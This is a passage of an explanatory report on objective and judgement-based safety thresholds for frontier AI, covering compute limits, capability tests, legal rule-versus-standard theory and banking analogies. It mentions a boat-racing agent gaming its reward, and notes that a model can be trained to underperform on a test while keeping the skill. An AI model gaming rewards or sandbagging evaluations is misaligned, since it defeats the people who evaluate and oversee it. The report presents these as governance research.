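# Objective and judgement-based compliance thresholds in frontier AI safety standards

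## What makes a safety threshold objective, and what makes it a matter of judgement?

Frontier developers are the handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The worry is that one of these models could help a terrorist build a biological weapon, help criminals attack a power grid, or act outside its makers' control. Most models can do none of these things, so heavy precautions for every model would make little sense. Governments and the companies themselves have therefore written rules that require a developer to take extra steps once a model reaches a certain point. Such a rule, whether voluntary or legal, is a safety standard, and the point at which it applies is a threshold. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out their thresholds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates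 AI models, lists twelve developers' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

A safety threshold is objective if competent, independent observers with the same data would agree on whether a model has reached it. It is judgement-based if an assessor must weigh evidence to decide, as when the test is whether risk is "acceptably low".

### Trigger, duty and the party who decides

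Clymer's early post *Safety standards* splits a standard into a triggering condition and the obligations that follow from it. In the post's example, the triggering condition is that a system could replicate autonomously, meaning that it could host itself and earn enough to pay its computing bills. The developer would then have to spend at least 5% of the training cost on security audits, over one month, before deploying the system.

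Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, works through a longer example. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.) His trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He assumes this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model meets this threshold, determined users must reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Securing the weights matters because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

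Someone has to decide whether a trigger has been met and whether a duty has been fulfilled. Clymer describes two ways a hypothetical national regulator could decide whether a system has a dangerous capability. It could hire outsiders to gather evidence and then judge that evidence "subjectively", or it could specify in advance an unambiguous procedure for measuring how far anyone has managed to elicit the capability. The capability may be the same in both cases, but the specified procedure makes the second method objective. It also lets the regulator pay bounties to auditors, because nobody has to argue afterwards about whether an auditor succeeded.

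The duty that a threshold triggers can also be a matter of judgement. Karnofsky concedes that "sufficiently strong security" is hard to define, because security consists of many practices and a weakness in one can undermine the rest. The EU's AI Act uses a count of arithmetic operations as its trigger, but one of the duties that follow is to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Observers might therefore agree that the Act covers a model but disagree about whether its developer has complied.

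### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is set on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, or can help a person do, as in Karnofsky's example of a weapons adviser. A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. When the paper was written, frontier developers did not appear to have set any such limit.

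Regulators have mostly used compute thresholds and developers capability thresholds, a division that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still describes. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, explains the developers' preference. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely connected to harm. Risk is the most directly linked to effects on society, but AI has no long record of accidents to count and may fail in ways nobody has seen. The Forum therefore treats capability as the workable compromise. It also describes a newer type, the outcome-based threshold, which Meta uses. The developer names an intolerable outcome, writes scenarios in which someone misuses a model to bring it about, and tests whether the model could uniquely enable one of them. This threshold still largely depends on what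 the model lets people do, but it also specifies the harm.

Documents use these labels differently. Koessler et al. point out that OpenAI called the thresholds in its 2023 framework "risk thresholds" but defined them by capability. Some writers define a capability threshold so that a model crosses it only if it has the capability and lacks adequate safeguards. They then need another term, usually "red line", for a capability that is unacceptable even with safeguards.

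### Four properties that come apart

People who call for "objective" thresholds tend to conflate four properties: the threshold is a number, competent observers would agree on the result, someone other than the developer can check the result, and crossing the threshold is associated with real danger. A threshold can have any one of these properties without the others.

Experts seem to distinguish between thresholds that outsiders can verify and thresholds that are expressed in numbers. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 and scored agreement from −2 to 2. The statement that thresholds should be verifiable by external actors scored highest, at 1.56. The statement that they should be quantitative, or at least expressed as numerical ranges, scored 0.62, and almost a third of respondents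 neither agreed nor disagreed with it. The sample was drawn largely from the OECD's network of AI experts, and the responses are opinions about what is desirable rather than evidence of what works. But they suggest that many people who want external verification don't feel strongly that thresholds should be quantitative.

A probability of catastrophe can rest almost entirely on judgement, even though it is a number. The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body, acknowledges in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that quantitative estimates of frontier AI risk often come from consulting experts, whereas nuclear engineers can often use historical failure rates. Suppose two competent teams read the same test results and, without any arithmetical mistake, reach different estimates of the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack that relies on the model. One team puts it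 at one in 10,000 and the other at one in 200. If the limit is one in 1,000, what the developer must do depends on which team it hired.

A test can be objective without using a number. One of Clymer's examples is whether a system can beat all the human competitors in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference. The answer is yes or no, and the human competitors would know it.

A compute threshold is objective, but compute is only loosely related to risk. Two auditors with the same training records and an agreed way of counting should reach the same total. Koessler and colleagues nevertheless call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data, better optimisation and new architectures can all raise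 capability without raising compute. A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss a small model that is dangerous or catch a large one that is harmless.

A compute count may also be harder for outsiders to check than its reputation suggests. The definition of objectivity assumes that observers have the same data, but only the developer has the data on compute. The threshold is still objective, but outsiders can't verify whether a model meets it until they see the developer's records. By contrast, any laboratory can download and test an open model, but laboratories may still disagree about whether the help it gives a novice is "meaningful".

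Whether a threshold tracks danger depends on both its wording and the measurement used to apply it. A risk threshold is defined in terms of harm, so it cannot target a harmless proxy. But if the risk estimate is poor, the threshold may separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones no better than a compute threshold would.

### What the threshold is for

How much it matters whether a threshold is objective or a matter of judgement depends on what the threshold is used for. It can determine who is covered by a regime, when a developer must adopt further safeguards, or whether a system may be trained further or released.

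Koessler and colleagues use compute to filter who is covered, since a developer can forecast it early in development. Missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one, because no later test applies to the missed model, whereas the harmless one only requires its developer to complete some evaluations and reports. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed disagreed about even this modest use of compute, with respondents from the private sector leaning slightly against it (−0.17) and everyone else leaning in favour (0.79).

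The threshold for requiring more safeguards is usually a capability. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "enabling capability" threshold and puts a separate threshold after it, for acceptable training or deployment. A model that has crossed the first may go ahead only if its safeguards bring it within the second. The second threshold depends more on judgement, although the decision it governs, whether to go ahead, has the highest stakes. Meta's example of an enabling capability, PhD-level proficiency in biology, is vague but at least suggests a test. At the later stage, OpenAI assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all the providers it assessed below 25% on defining their risk tolerances, and found that they often used words such as "severe" or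 "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

Drafting alone does not explain why some thresholds are left to judgement. Schuett and colleagues asked whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, and the mean answer was 0.00. They attribute this mainly to the unreliability of risk estimates.

Developers also use judgement when acting on thresholds that look clear-cut. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* describes Anthropic's 2026 system card for its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic concluded that the model had met its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one for novel weapons, yet it introduced protective measures in response to both, presumably as a precaution. An outsider therefore could not have inferred the company's conduct from its thresholds.

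### One duty, three triggers

An imaginary rule makes the differences easier to see. The duty is to secure the model weights before release, and to keep that half simple, it counts as done if an accredited firm has spent four weeks trying to steal the weights and failed. Only the trigger changes:

- The developer must secure the weights if training took more than 10²⁶ operations.
- The developer must secure the weights if the model scores 60% or more on a named test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology.
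- The developer must secure the weights if it judges that releasing the model without doing so would pose an unacceptable risk.

Suppose a developer releases a model and skips the security test. Under the compute version, anyone with the training records, such as a regulator with a right to inspect, an auditor or an employee, can tell whether the developer broke the rule. Members of the public can only estimate. Clymer suggests paying bounties to employees who prove that a company gave false evidence. Such a bounty would work best for this version of the rule, since one authentic log could settle the case.

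More people can check the score version, but only after the model is released. Until then, only the developer and those it invites can run the test. After release, any competent group with access to the model and the questions can run it and publish the result. Clymer would have the regulator fine a developer whose released system turns out to have had the capability all along, which would give developers a reason to search thoroughly for it before release.

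However, a score depends on how the tester runs the test. Different prompts, further training or extra tools can raise it, and a model that has already seen the answers may score well without having the skill. If the developer recorded 52% and a university group later gets 63%, the developer broke the rule only if "scores" means "could be made to score". Clymer defines a capability in this second sense, as whatever an actor with a set budget could get the system to do, given unrestricted access. This definition is closer to the real danger, but someone still has to set the budget. Outsiders who can use the model only with the company's filters in place may not see the capability at all.

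Under the judgement version, the rule applies only if the developer considers the risk unacceptable, so almost nobody could show a breach. Even if outsiders proved that the model was dangerous, the developer could say that it had weighed the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. A breach would come to light only through internal documents showing that the developer never made the assessment, or that it considered the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway. Rewriting the rule to read "if the risk is unacceptable" would let a regulator or a court substitute its own judgement for the developer's, but the developer still could not know beforehand what the regulator or court would decide.

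### What the dispute is about

The argument for moving from a compute threshold towards a judgement-based one is that the rule then tracks the risk of harm more closely. That risk depends on how many people want to cause harm, how well safeguards hold and how prepared society is, none of which an operation count or a test score measures. A judgement can take these factors into account, and can allow a large model that poses no threat. A judgement-based threshold also does not need rewriting each time someone finds a way to train models with less compute.

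When a threshold depends on judgement, only the person judging can say whether it has been crossed. This matters more because that person has a stake in the result. The experts in the survey agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), and nearly as strongly that companies may play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44). Koessler and colleagues find that fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable, but also gives the company a new reason to produce a low estimate. They recommend using risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

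Clymer's post instead argues that the right kind of threshold depends on who is deciding. National regulators could use their own judgement about when to impose obligations, while clear, legible evaluations matter mostly for companies regulating themselves and for coordination between countries. A regulator with legal powers can inspect a company and does not need others to be able to reach its conclusion independently. Rival companies and rival states have no such authority over them, so each must be able to check for itself whether the other has crossed the threshold. On this argument, voluntary frameworks have the greatest need for objective triggers. Most existing frameworks are voluntary, yet their criteria for release rely on words like "sufficiently" and "appropriately".

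## When do fixed rules work better than case-by-case judgement?

Lawmakers had to choose between objective and judgement-based tests long before AI. A traffic law can forbid driving faster than 55 miles per hour, or it can forbid driving at an unreasonable speed. Legal theorists call the 55 mph limit a rule, because the legislature settles in advance what drivers may do. They call the ban on unreasonable speed a standard, because its exact content stays open until a police officer or a court considers a particular drive. (The word is narrower here than in "safety standard", which covers both.)

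### The cost of deciding in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the best-known economic analysis of this choice, argues that whether a rule or an open standard is cheaper overall depends largely on how often the law applies. A rule costs more to write, because the lawmaker has to find out beforehand which conduct is harmful. But under a standard, everyone subject to the law has to work out what it requires, often with a lawyer's help, and a court has to work it out again if there is a dispute, which makes the standard more expensive to use. A legislature can spread the cost of studying safe speeds over millions of drivers, but it would waste money on a detailed rule for something that happens once a decade.

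Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, while an open standard costs S to write and s to apply. Over n applications, the rule is cheaper if R + nr < S + ns, or n > (R − S)/(s − r) when s is greater than r. For example, a hypothetical regulator might spend $10 million developing a test for a dangerous capability and $100,000 each time it runs the test. A vaguer duty might cost $1 million to draft and $1 million in expert time for each model. The test would be cheaper overall if the regulator used it on more than ten models.

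Few companies train frontier models, so cost alone tends to favour case-by-case judgement. Rapid change strengthens the case for it, because n includes only the times a rule is used before someone has to rewrite it. If a new training method makes a test useless after six models, the regulator never recovers the cost of developing the test.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey a law when they can easily find out what it requires. The specific requirements of an open standard are decided only after people have acted, so even someone who wants to comply may guess wrong.

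Montana's experience with speed limits shows how a judgement-based rule can leave people unsure what it requires. After Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, the state had no numerical daytime limit for cars on its highways. Drivers only had to keep to a speed that was reasonable under the conditions. In 1996 a highway patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 mph on a dry road in daylight. The officer considered this speed unreasonable but gave no opinion about what speed would have been reasonable, and he found no other fault with the driving. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court held that the law was too vague to satisfy the due process clause of the state constitution, because an ordinary motorist could not tell how fast was too fast and the answer would vary with the officer, judge or jury. The legislature brought back numerical limits the next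 year.

The officer may well have been right about the danger, but the court objected that drivers had no fair warning and that enforcement would be arbitrary. Both are problems even when individual judgements are sound. These problems matter less for a frontier developer, which has lawyers and can ask a regulator what it expects before releasing a model. But a regulator could still give different answers to two developers with similar models, and neither could work out which answer to expect from an open duty such as the AI Act's "adequate" cybersecurity.

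### How a rule misses its purpose

Some people drive safely at 60 mph and others dangerously at 50. A 55 mph limit is over-inclusive because it forbids some safe driving, and under-inclusive because it permits some dangerous driving. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in 1991 that, despite these errors, such a limit can be better than an order to "drive safely" because people can follow and enforce it more consistently.

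Kaplow's encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between cases from when the law gets its content, which is what makes it a rule or a standard. A legislature could set different speed limits for rain, darkness and heavy traffic. The law would still be a rule, but it would misclassify fewer drivers. A court that applied "reasonable speed" by asking only whether the car was going faster than 55 would make the same mistakes as a fixed limit of 55. Some of the inaccuracy that people attribute to rules therefore comes from keeping them simple.

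A detailed rule can include only the distinctions its drafters know about, and with new technology they often do not know which ones will matter. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that lawmakers often cannot write a law's purpose directly into a workable test, so they use a proxy, something easier to identify that usually accompanies what they care about. It defines governance misspecification as the proxy's failure to serve that purpose, either because the drafters were careless or because the technology changed.

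The institute borrows the idea from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming this would lead it to finish the race. The agent instead drove in circles, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire, because it could earn points by collecting the same bonuses over and over without finishing.

Governments have made similar mistakes. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit, so they were never technically "in orbit". They could still approach the United States from a direction its early-warning radars did not cover. The Soviets did not agree to ban such missiles until 1979.

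The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed even though nobody had planned to evade it. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes and wrote a detailed scheme for collecting royalties on digital recording devices. Those recorders never caught on, and the law's definition of a digital music recording excluded music stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied files from computers, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device, while recognising that this reading would leave the law largely ineffective.

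Broad wording does not reliably prevent a rule from covering too much or too little. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Read literally, the Act would cover employees who check social media at work against company policy, and prosecutors charged several people for roughly this kind of conduct before courts narrowed the Act's meaning. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes broad principles as "usually not over- or under-inclusive", but this is true only if the people applying them interpret them in line with their purpose.

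The institute recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing and updating rules often, and stating a law's purpose in its text. A stated purpose would help a court interpret an ambiguous term, but it would have done little about the missiles, because they complied with the treaty's clear wording.

### An assessor who gains from release

Comparing rules with judgement also requires estimating how often each is wrong and how much harm the errors do. Suppose developers release 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Missing a dangerous model does 50 units of harm, and flagging a harmless one does 1. The table compares a fixed rule with two assessors who examine each model individually, one with no stake in the outcome and one who profits when a model is released without restrictions. All the figures are invented.

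| Who or what decides | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed rule | 2 | 20 | 120 |
| Unbiased assessor | 1 | 5 | 55 |
| Assessor who gains from release | 5 | 2 | 252 |

The unbiased assessor makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the rule, so it does better however seriously each kind is weighted. The biased assessor also makes fewer mistakes than the rule overall, 7 against 22, and is almost as accurate as the unbiased assessor, at 93% against 94%. It still comes last because most of its mistakes are of the more serious kind.

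Whether the rule does better than the biased assessor depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to flag a harmless one. If a miss is c times as bad, the rule's total loss is 2c + 20 and the biased assessor's is 5c + 2. The two are equal when c is 6, so the biased assessor would be preferable if a miss were only five times as bad. The argument for a crude rule is therefore strongest when the harm is catastrophic and the safeguards are relatively cheap.

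A regulator may not know whether its assessor is biased. If the probability of bias is p, the expected loss from relying on judgement is 55 + 197p, which is lower than the rule's 120 only if p is less than about one third. This calculation assumes that the rule stays as accurate as it was at first. If new training methods made the rule miss 5 dangerous models instead of 2, while still flagging 20 harmless ones, its loss would rise to 270, compared with 252 for the biased assessor.

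### Bank capital and the dog with the frisbee

Nobody has error counts like these for frontier AI, but banking supervisors have tried both approaches on a large scale. They require banks to fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. One way to set the requirement is a leverage ratio, roughly capital divided by total assets. A risk-weighted ratio instead counts a safe government bond as a smaller asset than a risky business loan of the same size. Under the international agreement Basel II, supervisors could let large banks calculate many of these weights from their own risk models.

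A bank with $100 billion in assets and $4 billion in capital has a leverage ratio of 4%. If its models produce an average risk weight of 50%, its assets count as $50 billion and its risk-weighted ratio is 8%. If the average weight falls to 25%, the ratio doubles to 16% with no increase in capital. Unlike the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio can distinguish a careful bank from a reckless one, but it also gives the bank an incentive to rate its loans as safe.

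In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Bank of England economists Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros argued that a simple method may beat a complex one in finance, where past data are a poor guide to a crisis. They drew an analogy with a dog, which can catch a frisbee without solving the physics of its flight, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. In a sample of about 100 large banks, simple leverage ratios at the end of 2006 distinguished the banks that later failed from those that survived the financial crisis, while more complex risk-weighted ratios did not do so to a statistically significant degree.

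This evidence comes from a single crisis, and many of the banks had no binding leverage limit at the time, so they had little reason to arrange their business around one. The leverage ratio might predict failure less well once banks have to meet it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which negotiates the international rules, raised this problem in a 2013 discussion paper on simplicity and risk sensitivity. If a leverage ratio were the only limit, a bank could increase its expected profit by replacing safe assets with risky ones, since both would need the same capital.

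However, the replies did not show that banks' own estimates were reliable. Also in 2013, the Basel Committee published the results of an exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical borrowers. For the outliers, differences in modelling alone could move a 10% capital ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points, so the risk-weighted ratio was not objective even though it was a number.

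Disagreement of this kind could reflect self-interest as well as honest error. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig (2022) found in German loan data that banks that used their own models systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. This matches the biased assessor in the table, and it occurred even though supervisors had to approve the models. Frontier developers have a similar conflict of interest when they judge their own systems.

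Bank regulators ended up using both approaches. The Basel III agreement kept risk weights but added a minimum leverage ratio of 3% as a backstop, and a 2017 revision limited how far a bank's own models could reduce its capital requirement.

### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum of requirements for frontier AI, from high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a requirement to test models under a named protocol. Principles resemble open standards, except that the regulated company first decides what they require. The regulator then checks whether the company's conduct is consistent with them.

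"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends that policymakers start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. The regime would then probably become more rule-based as good practice emerged. Some parts of it can be more specific than others, and some requirements could be rules from the start.

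Regulators have reason to wait before setting fixed rules because nobody yet knows what many of them should contain. *From Principles to Rules* gives the example of a possible rule requiring developers to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. If a better method appeared, the regulator would have to rewrite the rule, and developers would have little reason to look for one while the old rule stood. Under a principle, a developer could adopt the better method immediately and explain why it is safer.

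A legislature can also keep a statute general and leave the detail to another body. Schuett and colleagues distinguish legislation, regulations issued by an agency, and voluntary technical standards, which normally become more specific in that order. In the EU, a company that follows certain officially recognised technical standards is presumed to comply with the law. An agency or standards body can revise its document without the legislature having to amend the statute.

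US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants and moved towards principles from the 1990s. The requirements had not prevented serious accidents such as Three Mile Island, and many people considered them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point to an important difference from frontier AI, where developers know more than regulators. The US military first developed nuclear technology, so regulators initially had more relevant expertise than industry did.

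Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions on which their recommendation depends. They assume that the technology's risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are new. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent better practices and can cope with regulatory uncertainty, but have incentives that diverge from the public interest. Finally, they assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that a regime with more rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

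Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, propose a flexible, principles-based UK regulator for the most advanced AI development. When they were writing, the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate frontier AI development but had not yet done so. Anderljung also co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*, so the two papers are not independent support for this approach.

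### Discretion before expertise

One objection to this sequence is that it gives developers the most discretion when the regulator knows the least. If developers' incentives differ from the public's and regulators lack the information to notice, the early years of the regime would resemble the last row of the table. The close oversight that Schuett and colleagues recommend is meant to prevent this. But after a legislature enacts a principle, which can take a single vote, the regulator may need years to recruit people who understand frontier models. If the legislature enacts the principle without providing for that oversight, the developer's interpretation of "safe and secure" will usually stand.

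The argument for case-by-case judgement depends largely on the assumption that regulators can assess practices better than they can write rules. This assumption has some merit, because a detailed rule must cover models that do not exist yet, while a regulator assessing a practice only has to examine what one company did and can compare it with what rivals did. However, the company knows more about its model than the regulator does, and it prepares most of the evidence. A regulator that lacks the expertise to design a good test may also struggle to spot flaws in the company's tests.

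An automated compliance assessor can mistake reassuring language for compliant conduct. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, asked a language model to judge whether promotions for cryptoassets complied with two British financial principles. Under the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, the model judged 74% of ordinary promotions correctly. Its accuracy was only 27% on non-compliant promotions containing reassuring statements, for example that the client could absorb a total loss. Under the other principle, that promotions be "fair, clear and not misleading", its accuracy on non-compliant promotions of this kind was still 92%.

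There were only 28 doctored texts across both principles, Sarkar alone supplied the labels, and a human examiner might have been harder to fool. Still, a regulator that reads developers' safety documents faces a comparable problem. Rules can be gamed too. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. But an engineer could show that the cars exceeded a numerical limit on the road, whereas a developer accused of breaching a principle can dispute what the principle required.

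Replacing the principles with detailed rules would not make the regulator better informed. When Congress wrote detailed rules for home recording, it misjudged which devices people would buy, and the law did not cover MP3 players. A regulator that wrote detailed capability rules before it understood the models could make the same mistake, and developers might then treat passing an outdated test as sufficient.

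It makes sense to choose between a fixed rule and a principle for each requirement according to how much the regulator must know to write it. A regulator needs little expertise to require that developers keep training records, report evaluation results before release, disclose serious incidents and give outside testers access. These requirements can be fixed rules from the start, and they would give the regulator the information it lacks. Deciding whether a particular set of safeguards is good enough takes far more knowledge, so the case for starting with a principle is stronger there.

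That still leaves the developer's judgement largely unchecked on the most important decision, whether to release the model. A crude fixed limit could serve as a backstop, much as the leverage ratio does in banking. It would block some harmless models, so it is justified only if it also blocks dangerous ones that the developer would have released.

The promised move towards rules may also come late. By the time the regulator is ready to write them, developers will have established practices that they chose when oversight was weak, and they will have reasons to defend those practices. Sarkar cites the legal scholar Julia Black, who traced the rise of principles-based regulation in finance and its retreat after the financial crisis.

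## How well do training-compute thresholds work?

A training-compute threshold is the closest thing frontier AI has to a 55 mph speed limit. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP and several American measures have used 10²⁶, and a developer can tell before training starts whether a planned model will exceed either number. It is much less clear whether these thresholds identify the dangerous models, and changes in how companies build AI since 2024 have made it even less clear.

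### Counting the operations

A language model's parameters are essentially its weights, which training adjusts as the model processes text. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the most common kind of model, a good estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

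Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) and trains on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³). The formula gives 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above a threshold of 10²⁵ and below one of 10²⁶. The example model is about the size of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024.

Someone who doesn't know the model's design can instead calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve (the utilisation) and the training time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of top speed. At 40% utilisation, training the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 37,000 of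 these chips running for 90 days.

An auditor who knew the number of chips and the dates but had to guess the utilisation might put it between 30% and 50%. The compute estimate would then range from 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 4.5 × 10²⁵. This range is wide, but it lies entirely between the two thresholds. Errors of this size matter only for models close to a threshold.

A bigger source of disagreement is what to include, because training has several stages. In the first and usually largest, pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples, reward it for good answers, and connect it to tools. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the calculation has no agreed standard and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The AI Act instead counts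 everything intended to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

Some model designs also make the operation count ambiguous. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold. Putting the full trillion into the formula gives 9 × 10²⁵, nine times the threshold. A rule can remove this ambiguity by stating explicitly that only operations the chips actually perform count.

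### Why regulators chose compute

The main attraction of compute is that developers can estimate it before training, because they have to budget for chips months ahead. They can then protect the training run from the start. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often discover what a system can do only after training or even after deployment, when someone may already have stolen it.

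Compute is also measurably related to how good a model is. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which relate training compute to a model's loss, a measure of its errors when it predicts text. More compute, spent on a sensible mix of parameters and data, reliably reduces loss. Models with lower loss also tend to be better at practical tasks, though this improvement is less smooth. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, which scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring rather than sudden gains in ability. Either way, a developer that trains a much larger model than anyone has before may find abilities nobody predicted, which is a reason to look closely at the largest runs.

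Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to fake. A company can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the skill the test is meant to measure, but with a given training method it can't cut compute without making the model worse. More compute also costs more money. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10²⁵ run cost about $7 million and those for a 10²⁶ run about $70 million, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups. A cloud provider can also confirm how much computing a customer bought without seeing the customer's code or data, although what an outsider can verify depends on access to records and data centres.

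Training compute does not measure how dangerous a model is, and defenders of compute thresholds don't claim that it does. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter that determines which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. EU law already uses a similar filter for online platforms. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates, although reaching that number does not in itself make it dangerous.

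### Small models that beat large ones

The best-known critique, published in July 2024, is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). It argued that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and performance was changing too fast for any fixed threshold to stay relevant. At the time, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer.

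Much of Hooker's evidence concerned small models that outperformed larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score by a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credited cleaner data and better training techniques, including training small models on the output of larger ones.

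These comparisons use parameter counts, though, while the thresholds are set in FLOP. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Llama used roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 4 × 10²⁴, so Falcon had 22 times the parameters but only about five times the compute. Llama still performed better, which supports Hooker's point, but much less strongly than the difference in parameters would. Both models were also below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the comparison doesn't show that any model under the threshold matched the most capable ones above it.

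Hooker's objection about different kinds of model is stronger. Models of images or proteins need far less compute than language models, and a model that serves many languages needs more than one that serves a single language equally well. A single threshold therefore misses specialised models and penalises multilingual ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, tried to address this with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. One protein model already exceeded that by a factor of six, with no clear sign that it was more dangerous than its predecessors. Hooker also points out that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training data.

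Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what compute thresholds are for. But they are unsure whether a threshold makes sense for biological tools, because these need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models and too many laboratories could cross any useful line. The two sides disagree more about how good a first filter has to be than about how good a proxy compute is. Hooker objects that nobody has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. An arbitrary number is tolerable if it is roughly right and only triggers further testing, but it would be much harder to defend if it decided which models a company may release.

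### The threshold loses its meaning over time

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in two years, which is still just above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the same capability will take 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well below the threshold.

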